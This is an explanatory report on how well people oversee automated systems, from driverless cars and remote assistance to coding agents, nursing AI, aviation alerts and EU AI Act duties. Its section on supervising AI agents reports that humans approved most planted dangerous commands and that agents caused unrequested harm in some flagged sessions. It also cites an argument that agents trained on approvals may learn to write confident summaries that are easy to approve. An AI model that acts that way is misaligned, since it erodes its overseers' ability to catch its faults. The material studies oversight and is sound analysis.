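Suppose a faulty motor pulls the steering gently to one side on a motorway. Nearly all drivers with their hands on the wheel may be able to hold the lane, so the hazard is C1 and the steering has to meet level B. If the carmaker then lets drivers read while the car steers, far fewer may respond in time, so the hazard becomes C3 and the same steering has to meet level D. The level D target for random hardware failures is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, ten times stricter than at level B.

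This arrangement has the same weakness as Boeing's severity rating for MCAS, because overestimating the driver leads to less reliable equipment. To claim C1, a carmaker needs evidence that 99% of drivers would cope, which again takes about 300 representative trials without a failure.

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, takes a different approach to software. Engineers place each software function in one of five control categories, according to how much control the function has and what could stop it from causing harm. LDRA, which sells software testing tools, explains that the category and the severity of the hazard together determine the minimum safety work. The last column below gives that work for a catastrophic hazard.

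| Category | What the software does | Minimum safety work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware with no assured chance for anyone or anything to intervene safely | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test in depth |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or displays information that calls for immediate action by an operator | The same as for category 1 |
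| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, or informs critical decisions, with independent backups | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test in depth |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator who does not have to act on it to prevent an accident | Analyse requirements and architecture; test in depth |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over anything that affects safety | None |

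For a catastrophic hazard, categories 1 and 2 require the same analysis, so adding an operator who has time to intervene does not reduce the developer's work. Category 3 requires less analysis, but it also requires independent backups. An operator who sees only what the software displays would not be an independent backup.

Analysts following US military guidance traditionally set the probability of a software error in a fault tree to 1 unless they have analysis to support a lower figure. Under a similar rule for people, they would assume that the operator misses the machine's error until they have evidence otherwise.

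The categories describe the control that designers give the software, which may differ from the control it has in use. A program that only recommends targets might be classed as "influential", but if its users accept almost every recommendation, it in effect makes the decision. CRUSER argues that current methods, including this standard, do not do enough to clarify who is responsible for the behaviour of a human-machine team.

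### The school bus in Austin

At Level 4, the person's role may consist of answering questions. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle that keeps driving itself, whereas in remote driving the distant person steers and brakes.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo car with nobody inside was approaching from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop, and three others then passed the bus.

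The Waymo car sent a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

People who supervise machines often accept a machine's wrong answer, but the reverse happened in Austin, where the car acted on a wrong answer from a person. The car had correctly stopped and would not have broken the law if it had stayed there until the bus moved, so adding a person made the result worse on this occasion.

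The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause or explained what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, or why the answer was wrong. The agent may have been careless, but a poor picture or a badly placed camera could produce the same reply. An investigator would also want to know how often the correct answer to this question is "No", because people who nearly always give the same answer may start giving it by habit.

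Designers could have expected an agent to be wrong sometimes. A wrong "Yes" leaves the car waiting behind a bus that is not loading, while a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be crossing. A safer design might require a second agent to confirm a "No", or keep the car stopped as long as its own cameras detect flashing lights or a stop arm. Either would cause some unnecessary delays.

According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, the Austin school district counted at least 19 cases in which Waymo cars broke the law around school buses. In December 2025 Waymo told regulators that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The car in the January incident used the same generation of the driving system. As the size of the recall shows, a design mistake in shared software affects every car that runs it, while a driver's bad habit affects only one car at a time.

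### What companies disclosed about remote assistance

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies that operate automated vehicles: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office based *Remote Back Seat Operators* on their replies. The inquiry was by his office, not a Senate committee, and its language is openly critical of the industry.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. An assessor needs that number to estimate the risk. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong and the car acts on it. A fleet that sends 100 requests a day would have such an event about every ten days, while one that sends 10,000 would have about ten a day. The companies may be right that assistance is only an occasional aid, but outsiders can't check this.

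The companies also said that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. Waymo, for example, wrote that its driving system can reject an agent's suggestions. The Austin car did not reject the dangerous advice it received. A vehicle can reject advice only if it has enough information to detect the danger, and it usually asks for help because it lacks some of that information. A developer whose safety case lists the agent and the car as safeguards against each other's mistakes therefore has to show which mistakes each can catch.

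Markey's office gives considerable attention to where agents work. Half of Waymo's agents are overseas and need a driving licence from the country where they work, not a US one. Knowledge of traffic law where the car is driving matters when the question is about a school bus. The average one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for overseas agents and 150 for those in the United States. That extra tenth of a second matters much less if the car is stopped until an agent answers a yes-or-no question. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. Delay is a greater concern for Tesla, whose agents can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

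The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented it.

### One person and many machines

Driverless vehicles save labour only if each human agent can look after several of them. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can handle. They commonly estimate it by dividing the time a machine can run without attention by the time each intervention takes, then adding one. If a car can run for an hour without help and each intervention takes 30 seconds, the estimate is 121 cars.

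That number is far too high in practice, because cars do not take turns asking for help. Let *u* be the share of an agent's time spent answering and *s* the average time per answer. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before the agent starts on a request:

wait = *s* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

| Cars per agent | Share of time spent answering | Average wait |
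|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 96 | 80% | 2 minutes |
| 108 | 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 114 | 95% | 9.5 minutes |

Going from 96 cars to 114 adds less than a fifth to the work but makes the average wait almost five times as long. A company can shorten the waits by letting many agents share one queue. It also has to keep agents from rushing when the queue grows, because a hurried answer may be worse than a late one.

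The formula assumes that cars request help independently, but a power cut can make cars across a whole city request it at once. School Bus Fleet reports that hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections during a blackout in San Francisco and blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo later said that its cars had sent a surge of requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights, which led to a backlog. If 100 cars each send a request within a few minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, a single agent needs 50 minutes to answer them all, so staffing for an average day does little to prepare for such a surge.

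Remote agents are limited by unfamiliarity as well as time. Bainbridge's plant operators needed a quarter of an hour or more to get a feel for one process, but a remote agent may see a street for the first time when the request arrives. The agent has to understand the scene from whatever the car sends, answer, and then switch to a different street. Agents also depend on the cars to request help. A car that misjudges a situation with high confidence sends no request, and an agent responsible for 60 cars is unlikely to be watching it.

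An aircraft in flight cannot stop and wait, as a car usually can, even if the car blocks traffic. Neogi and colleagues expect a person who oversees several fast, heavy aircraft to work differently from a pilot or an airline dispatcher, with different safety concerns. Experience from those two jobs may therefore be a poor guide to this one.

According to the blogger Donnelly, a proposed US law would limit how many vehicles one agent may oversee. Such a limit would be easy to enforce, but no single number suits every fleet. The safe number depends on how often the vehicles need help, how long each request takes to handle, what happens while they wait, and how likely several are to need help at once.

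### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Its user may approve each action, watch and interrupt, or come back when the work is finished. Much of the best data on these choices comes from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its coding agent, Claude Code.

People give AI agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to actively monitoring the agent.

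That is plausible, but a user who interrupts has not necessarily caught a fault. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of cases), and in another 17% of cases they interrupted because the agent was slow or doing too much. We also cannot tell from the data how many faults users missed. On Anthropic's service for outside developers, people were involved in 87% of the simplest actions but only 67% of the most complex, which are probably the hardest to check.

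#### How well people review commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

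Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks risky ones. The program blocked 937 commands, or 89%. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 it let through. If both had checked every command, they would together have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the human check would have added about half a percentage point.

The result also clearly shows that the two checks were dependent. Testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the program blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. An analyst who assumed the checks were independent would have expected the testers to catch about 16 of the 116 missed commands, but they caught six.

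The testers were not working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when a command could delete their own files. But Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, so the difference might not be entirely due to auto mode. Still, both comparisons favor auto mode, and they are good evidence against relying on a person to approve every command.

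Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for most individual and team users, which changes the human's part again. If the checking program blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. After a long period without reviewing any commands, the user then has to judge them just when the agent keeps attempting things that look risky. Bainbridge's argument applies directly here. For major changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

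#### Whether oversight wears people down

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse over time, because using agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They describe a feedback loop in which people who rely on an agent get less practice judging its work, so they approve more of it without careful thought. If developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would further weaken the next round of oversight.

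Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and the user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but say that a tired person may not read them carefully and that no display removes the fatigue of a long session. The third is that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that much alignment training relies on people's ratings, which are unreliable if people prefer fluent and agreeable answers.

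Anthropic's experiment supports part of this argument. Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop is consistent with fatigue or habit within a session, but it does not show a loss of ability that persists after rest. Mitchell and colleagues also present no data showing that the full feedback loop has occurred.

Even early in a session, testers in the experiment approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Breaks and rotation, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, might keep people near their starting performance, but that was already too poor for a safeguard. Their proposals to change the task look more promising. An organisation can limit what an agent may do without approval, or group related actions so that a person reviews them together. It can also give consequential decisions to someone who does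 not benefit from approving them, since an agent's user normally wants the job finished.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly accepts that people cannot approve every step of long tasks. It recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and that approval requirements be loosened for agents that have proved reliable. Anthropic's data give some support to asking people for fewer, larger decisions, since users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections will be about preference rather than safety, so a developer would still have to test whether people spot a dangerous plan.

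Loosening approval requirements for reliable agents is sensible, but the people still responsible for catching faults then see fewer of them. Running several agents at once also multiplies the amount of work to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result oversight saturation and warns that it can exist unnoticed long before anything goes wrong. Counting completed reviews would not detect it, because people can keep completing reviews without examining the work.

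### Evidence for each level of autonomy

The table lists what an assessor should ask for as the human's part changes. One system can fit several rows, as a driverless car does when it drives alone, signals for help and shares its agent with other cars.

| Level of autonomy | Human task | Main failure | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | Decide and act | Following wrong advice or rejecting good advice | Decisions by typical users on cases with right and wrong advice |
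| The machine acts after approval | Check each action | Approving by habit | Share of planted dangerous actions that people reject, including late in long sessions |
| The machine acts while a person monitors | Notice faults and take over | Missing a rare fault or responding too late | Detection rates and full response times for faults that people do not expect |
| The machine acts alone and asks for help | Answer requests | A wrong or late answer, or no request when one is needed | Number of requests, error rate of answers, and tests of whether the machine rejects bad ones |
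| One person supervises many machines | Decide which machine needs attention first | Overload when many need help together | Waiting times and errors at peak demand, including events that affect the whole fleet |
| The machine acts with no one able to intervene | Design, maintain and dispatch it | One mistake repeated in every machine, or use outside the intended conditions | Tests of the machine without human rescue, and checks on software changes, maintenance and dispatch |

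## Testing the team and monitoring it in service

Developers often test the machine and the people who will use it separately, but no formula turns the two sets of results into a result for the team. Suppose an AI judges 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a nurse working alone judges 80 correctly. If their mistakes fall on different patients and the nurse always knows which judgement to trust, the team gets all 100 right. If the nurse always follows the AI, the team gets 90 right. If the nurse accepts all ten of the AI's mistakes and wrongly rejects 15 of its correct judgements, the team gets 75 right, fewer than either would alone.

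Separate tests can also fail to show how a team performs as the work gets harder. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes a method for finding "brittleness", where a team's performance collapses in critical situations. For example, a nurse who catches the AI's mistakes on a quiet ward may miss them when three patients deteriorate at once.

### The Ohio State nursing experiment

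Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods developed this method and used it in an unusually large experiment, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant assessed ten historical intensive care cases in a simulated remote monitoring task.

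For every case, participants saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four conditions:

- no help from AI
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI annotations that highlighted relevant data
- both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They did well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

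*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) gives the three researchers' main results. Participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

A loss can exceed 100% because the researchers measured the change against how well participants, without AI, told emergencies from other cases. Suppose that without AI they rated emergencies three points higher on average than other cases. A 60% improvement would widen that gap to 4.8 points, and a 100% loss would close it. A 120% loss would reverse it, so participants would worry more about stable patients than about those in danger.

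The nurses and the AI seemed to have complementary strengths, since the AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own. But participants consistently got those easy cases wrong when they came with a misleading prediction. The annotations did little to help, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Rayo said that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". The researchers found that participants could not reliably tell when a prediction was wrong, and do not blame a lack of effort or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

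#### Why an average is not enough

Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) lists two minimum requirements that the researchers draw from this experiment. Developers should test people and AI together, and do so across the whole range of AI performance, from strong to weak.

Simple arithmetic supports the second requirement. The ranges that the researchers found include a gain of 60% when the AI is right and a loss of 110% when it is badly wrong. With those figures, an AI that is right for 90% of patients and badly wrong for the rest produces an average gain of 43%. The average would still be slightly positive if the AI were badly wrong for a third of patients. A hospital that saw only the average might buy the system without learning that it made nurses much worse at judging some patients.

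The experiment measured ratings of concern rather than treatment. On a real ward, a nurse with doubts could examine the patient or ask a colleague. The largest losses also occurred when the AI was most misleading, and they don't show how often that happens.

The researchers argue that years of experience do not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes, but their sample of twelve licensed nurses is too small to settle this. In Dratsch and colleagues' mammography study, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners did. Developers should therefore measure the effect of experience in their own setting.

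### Designing a team test

A good test includes cases that people find easy and cases they find hard, with correct and incorrect machine outputs for each. The table shows what each combination reveals.

| Case | Machine is right | Machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for a person alone | Whether the machine slows people down or makes them doubt a correct answer | Whether it talks people out of what they already know |
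| Hard for a person alone | Whether people accept help when they need it | Whether anything on the screen allows them to catch the mistake |

Some participants should work without the machine, or each participant should handle some cases without it, to provide the baseline that the trial with physicians in Pakistan lacked.

The workload in the test has to resemble that of the real job, including interruptions and other duties. A nurse who assesses ten cases in a quiet room has far more attention to spare than one with eight patients and a ringing phone. The test should also include the busiest conditions in which the safety case still relies on the person.

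Experimenters then plant various machine errors, such as obvious mistakes, plausible mistakes, missing alerts and late alerts. Frequent errors keep participants unusually watchful, but a realistic rate may make the experiment too long. Experimenters can instead use two rates, such as one error in 10 cases and one in 50. If people miss a larger share of errors at the lower rate, the developer should expect them to miss an even larger share in service, where errors are rarer.

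Participants are harder to surprise after the first planted error because they start watching for more. Experimenters should therefore report each person's response to the first error separately. They can tell participants that the test includes machine faults, but not which faults or when.

The results should include the share of errors that people detect, the full time until the situation is safe, and the harm that would have followed. Experimenters also have to count the correct outputs that people reject, or a team that rejects every output will get a perfect score.

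Participants' own impressions are a poor substitute for measurement. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by the AI research organisation METR, in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20% faster. Newer tools may well save developers time, but the study is a good reason to time the work.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose that people miss each machine error with probability *q*, and that the trials are independent. The probability that they miss none of *n* errors is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result, set this probability to 5% and solve for *q*:

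(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *q* is small, ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q*, so the 95% upper bound is *q* ≈ 3/*n*. If the true miss rate were any higher, a perfect result would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Errors planted, all caught | Exact upper bound on the miss rate | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
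| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a developer would then need roughly 470 trials instead of 300 to show a miss rate below 1%.

Testers plant errors because natural ones take too long to collect. If a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, people have to review about 300,000 cases to encounter 300 natural errors. At one case a minute, that takes 5,000 hours.

Testing the same people repeatedly saves less effort than it seems to, because one person's results tend to be similar. Giving 30 people ten planted errors each produces 300 trials. If the correlation between results from the same person is 0.1, a standard correction divides the 300 by 1 + (9 × 0.1), which leaves the equivalent of about 158 independent trials. The bound is then about 2% instead of 1%. The trials are also less surprising, because in nine out of ten of them the person has already met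 a planted error.

### Choosing the people

The 737 MAX simulator tests left out alerts that made the real emergency harder to handle. Testers who are too well prepared can also make a design look safer than it is. A test pilot may know which fault is coming, have worked on the aircraft for years and have helped write its procedures.

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) advises manufacturers not to use development test pilots as participants if they helped to develop the design or prepare the test. It defines a "naïve" pilot as one who has no prior knowledge of the test plan and had no part in developing the system.

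For certification tests, GAMA suggests preferring airline and other operational pilots, then the manufacturer's customer support pilots, and last development test pilots. Early in a project the order is nearly reversed, because engineers need people who can explain what is wrong with an unfinished design. GAMA still sees benefits in involving operational pilots early, while changes are cheap.

It also recommends including some participants with roughly the minimum flight hours for the aircraft and others with more than 3,000. Both members of a two-pilot crew should come from the same airline, so that differences in company procedures do not distort the result. A hospital could seek a similar range by including newly qualified nurses, agency staff and people who work nights.

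Training for test participants needs similar care. GAMA wants them to have enough of it that experimenters can rule out poor training as the cause of a mistake, but warns that dwelling on a particular alert could lead crews to expect that failure. Participants may also be better prepared than real users. If a hospital plans to give staff a 20-minute introduction, a test of people who had two days of coaching will not predict what the staff do.

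GAMA recommends three to five crews, and more than three for designs that are especially new, complex or integrated with other systems. That is enough to reveal common problems. If a confusing display misleads half of all crews, there is a 97% chance that it will mislead at least one of five. But if it misleads one crew in ten, the chance is only 41%. Even if all five crews respond correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 45%.

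Manufacturers cannot easily get more data by putting the same operational pilots through repeated failures. GAMA warns that this can tire pilots, reduce their confidence and teach them responses that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly. It gives no measurements of how much better expert testers do, so analysts can't correct an expert's result by a standard factor, and the test participants need to be representative from the start.

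### What monitoring in service can reveal

Even a thorough test covers only a few hundred cases, while a system in service may handle that many in a day. Service data can therefore show whether people behave as assumed in the safety case.

In aviation, for example, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) commands pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes dangerously close. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar recordings from busy European airspace to examine pilots' responses to 1,176 of these commands. According to IFATCA, the international air traffic controllers' federation, the study found that pilots followed only 38% of the commands correctly and flew in the opposite direction after 34%.

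The result depends partly on how analysts score a response. One method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with fixed thresholds. This can count a good response as a failure, because a descending aircraft may still be descending several seconds after its pilot reacts properly to a command to climb. A second method gives credit for a large change in vertical speed in the right direction. The airline association IATA prefers the second method and wants airlines to apply it to their own flight data, including the response time.

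Not every deviation is equally dangerous. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from CANSO, an organisation of air traffic service providers, points out that some encounters in which aircraft keep the required distance could still have ended badly, while some breaches carry little risk. But the poor responses did matter in the encounters Michalski and Drozdowski studied. The vertical distance they measured between the aircraft at their closest point improved when pilots followed the command correctly and got worse when they did not.

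The radar data cannot show why pilots responded as they did, and the study did not investigate the reasons. Better training is one remedy. Airbus also offers two design changes, one that reduces the number of commands in crowded airspace and another that helps crews follow them. Airbus has a commercial interest in selling them, but changing the design is reasonable when so many trained pilots do not respond as the system requires.

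#### Signals to record

Most organisations that use AI can collect some of the following data from their existing systems.

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Approval by habit, if it stays high when the machine gets worse | A high rate is appropriate if the machine is nearly always right |
| Overrides | Distrust, poor advice or successful corrections | The count does not show whether the person was right |
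| Time to respond | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the output, or responses too slow to help | An average hides the slowest cases |
| Near misses | Faults that people caught late, and how they recovered | More reports may mean only that staff trust the reporting system |
| Results on planted errors | The share of known errors that people miss | People may learn to recognise the planted ones |

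Acceptance rates are especially easy to misread because they don't show whether the rejected recommendations were wrong. Suppose two wards each receive 100 recommendations, five of them wrong, and each accepts 95. Staff in the first ward reject the five wrong ones, while staff in the second reject five correct ones and accept all the mistakes.

To tell the difference, the organisation has to find out which recommendations were right. Reviewing overrides is not enough, because a mistake that everyone accepted leaves no override. The organisation should also have someone check a random sample of accepted outputs against independent evidence, without seeing the first person's decision.

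Planting errors in live work measures more directly how often people catch them. Airport security services already insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. A hospital or software company that tried something similar would have to guarantee that a planted error could never reach a patient or a live system, even if the person missed it.

### When people depart from the design assumptions

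An airline or hospital can observe what its staff do, but often does not know what the manufacturer assumed they would do. EASA's *Reporting of Occurrences Involving Human Interventions Linked to Flight Deck Design* (2024) gives this as the reason for assigning the analysis to manufacturers and urging airlines to send them better reports.

EASA groups the behaviours to report under perception, planning and decision-making, response, and communication. They include noticing a signal too late, taking the right action at the wrong time and operating the wrong control. EASA also recommends reporting such events from simulator training, and events where the airline is unsure that the design contributed. A report should describe who noticed the problem and when, and how the crew recovered. Describing the recovery is valuable because it records what people contribute, which error counts leave out.

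EASA's method for analysing these reports appears in EASA's *Analysis of occurrence reports and determination of possible unsafe conditions* (2023), the consultation draft of guidance that the agency completed in 2024. The manufacturer works through three questions:

1. Did the crew depart from the behaviour that the manufacturer assumed during certification?
2. Did the cause lie in the design, the procedures, the training or some combination?
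3. Did the event create an unsafe condition, or could it do so in worse circumstances that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee?

The method would also work for the AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. Suppose its safety case assumes controllers will correct a bad order with at least 60 seconds to spare, and the log shows a correction with 15 seconds left. The aircraft stayed far enough apart, so nobody broke a rule, but the controller acted later than the safety case assumed, which answers the first question. The cause might be a late alert, a procedure that made the controller finish another task first, or training that never covered this kind of error. For the third question, the analyst asks whether the controller would still have been in time with heavier traffic or a blocked radio channel.

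For equipment, a manufacturer can argue that a dangerous event is improbable enough to accept. EASA's draft does not allow that argument in its usual form for human performance, because EASA considers probability calculations generally unfeasible there. The manufacturer must instead show that its means of preventing, detecting and managing the problem are robust enough to make the event unlikely. This avoids false precision, but "robust enough" leaves a lot to judgement. Developers with data on planted errors should also report the measured miss rate.

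The guidance is not binding and applies to large aeroplanes, but its division of labour would suit other fields, provided developers tell their customers what they have assumed. For example, a hospital cannot report that nurses take longer than expected to check a warning if the supplier never said how long it expected them to take.

### When to reopen the assessment

An assessment covers a particular machine, group of people and way of working. If any of these changes, the evidence may no longer apply. Software updates are the most common of these changes, and an update can weaken the team even if it improves the machine.

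For example, suppose an AI used to get 20 cases in 1,000 wrong, nearly all of them patients with pacemakers, and staff learned to double-check those patients. A new version gets only ten wrong, but they are scattered among other patients, so staff who still focus on pacemaker patients may catch fewer of the mistakes. If they used to catch 18 of the 20 and now catch two of the ten, uncorrected errors rise from two to eight per 1,000 cases.

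AI Frontiers makes a related argument about patches, which are small fixes for known faults. Tests will always miss some vulnerabilities, and a patch can add new ones, so it recommends that developers put more effort into helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures. Developers should still fix known faults, but they then need to retest the team on the case that prompted the patch and on cases it used to handle well.

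Staffing changes deserve the same treatment. When Uber went from two safety drivers in each test car to one, it changed a safeguard, just as removing a sensor would have. The table gives suggestions for how much to repeat.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Software update that leaves outputs and displays the same | Automated tests that confirm nothing has changed |
| Update that changes the machine's mistakes, confidence or explanations | Team trials with the new kinds of error |
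| New display, alert threshold or approval rule | Detection and response-time trials |
| Fewer staff, longer shifts or more machines per person | Trials at peak workload and late in a shift |
| New group of users, or use in new conditions | Trials with those users or in those conditions |
| Service data outside the limits set in the safety case | A search for the cause, then any affected trials |

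The organisation should choose those limits before the system enters service, when there are no unwelcome results to explain away. If the safety case accepts a miss rate of 5% and the organisation plants 60 errors a month, it should expect about three misses a month. At that rate, seven or more would occur by chance in only about 3% of months, so it is sensible to reopen the assessment after a month with seven misses rather than wait far longer for an accident.

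### Privacy and trust

Records of every override and pause also show how each person works, so staff may reasonably fear that managers will use them to rank or discipline people. That fear can make the data unreliable. If a company questions anyone who approves an output in under five seconds, people will learn to wait six seconds before they click, whether or not they read it. Staff who expect to be punished for near misses may stop reporting them.

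EASA's reporting guidance offers some protection. EASA asks airlines to remove identifying details from the supporting information, and to include flight recorder data only if their monitoring programme and their rules on protecting crew identity permit it. Other employers could adopt similar limits by giving the raw data to a safety team instead of line managers, deleting it after a fixed period and agreeing its uses with staff in advance.

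Removing names does not guarantee anonymity. If only two controllers work a night shift, the time of an event is enough to identify them. Anonymous data also can't show that one person needs more training or that most late responses come from people on their sixth consecutive shift. A safety team may therefore need a confidential way to contact the person involved, as long as the employer cannot use that contact to discipline them for an honest mistake.

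The most intrusive monitoring, such as a camera pointed at someone's face, needs the strongest justification. A few seconds of inattention in a test car can kill, and an alert from such a camera could have prevented the Tempe crash. But checking a sample of an insurance claims reviewer's finished work would reveal most of the same problems without filming anyone.

Planted errors raise a question of trust because they involve deceiving staff. Employers should tell staff that these tests take place, but not when, and should use the results to assess how the work is arranged. If a third of the staff miss the same planted error, the fault is most likely in the display, the workload or the training, and disciplining the people who missed it would not fix any of these.

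## What laws and standards require of the human's part

A developer who plants errors in live work and repeats team trials after each major update is probably doing more than the law requires. Many rules require an organisation to have a person oversee the machine, but fewer require evidence that this person can notice and correct the machine's mistakes in time. ISO 26262 and the US provision on pilot response times do require such evidence, although the US provision may not be in force yet. The table compares five other sets of rules on this point.

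| Rules | Who has to comply | Evidence about the person | Legal force in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Suppliers and users of high-risk AI | Competence, training and authority, but no measured performance | Binding law, but these duties do not apply yet |
| EASA's rules for cockpits and AI | Applicants for approval, mainly manufacturers | For cockpit equipment, proof that trained crews can do their tasks | Binding for cockpits through certification; AI rules at the proposal stage |
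| US directive on autonomous weapons | Military organisations and commanders | Operator training and an understandable interface, alongside realistic weapon tests | Binding inside the Department of Defense |
| UK directive on dependable AI | Ministry of Defence teams | Records of who is responsible, how they keep control and what they understand | Internal policy |
| Code for autonomous ships | Shipowners, designers and remote operations centres | Demonstrated competence, and operators' participation in validation | Voluntary |

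### The EU AI Act

The AI Act reserves its main oversight duties for "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems for purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that already fall under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

Suppose an employer buys an AI that ranks job applicants. According to the amended text on the European Commission's page *Article 14*, the supplier (the "provider") has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the employer to carry out.

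The employer is the "deployer" and has separate duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

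These duties require more than having a person present. A recruiter who could see the ranking but had no power to reinstate a rejected applicant would not meet them. Neither article, though, specifies how well the recruiter must perform. The provider has to document its assessment of the oversight measures, but neither article expressly requires it to measure how many bad rankings recruiters catch. For most systems in Annex III, the provider also checks its own compliance, without an outside assessor.

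Deployers may settle for even less. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes teams that point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight properly. A chart can show who the reviewer is, but not whether the reviewer has time to read the applications.

#### Automation bias in the text of the law

Article 14 names automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on the machine's output, and requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. They also question whether the law should require awareness alone or regulate the risk itself.

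The experiments support their doubts, since a course on AI did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. A provider could put a warning about automation bias in the manual and claim to have met the duty, with little effect on what recruiters do. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards draw on the research. A standard could, for example, require providers to test how often typical users accept a wrong output.

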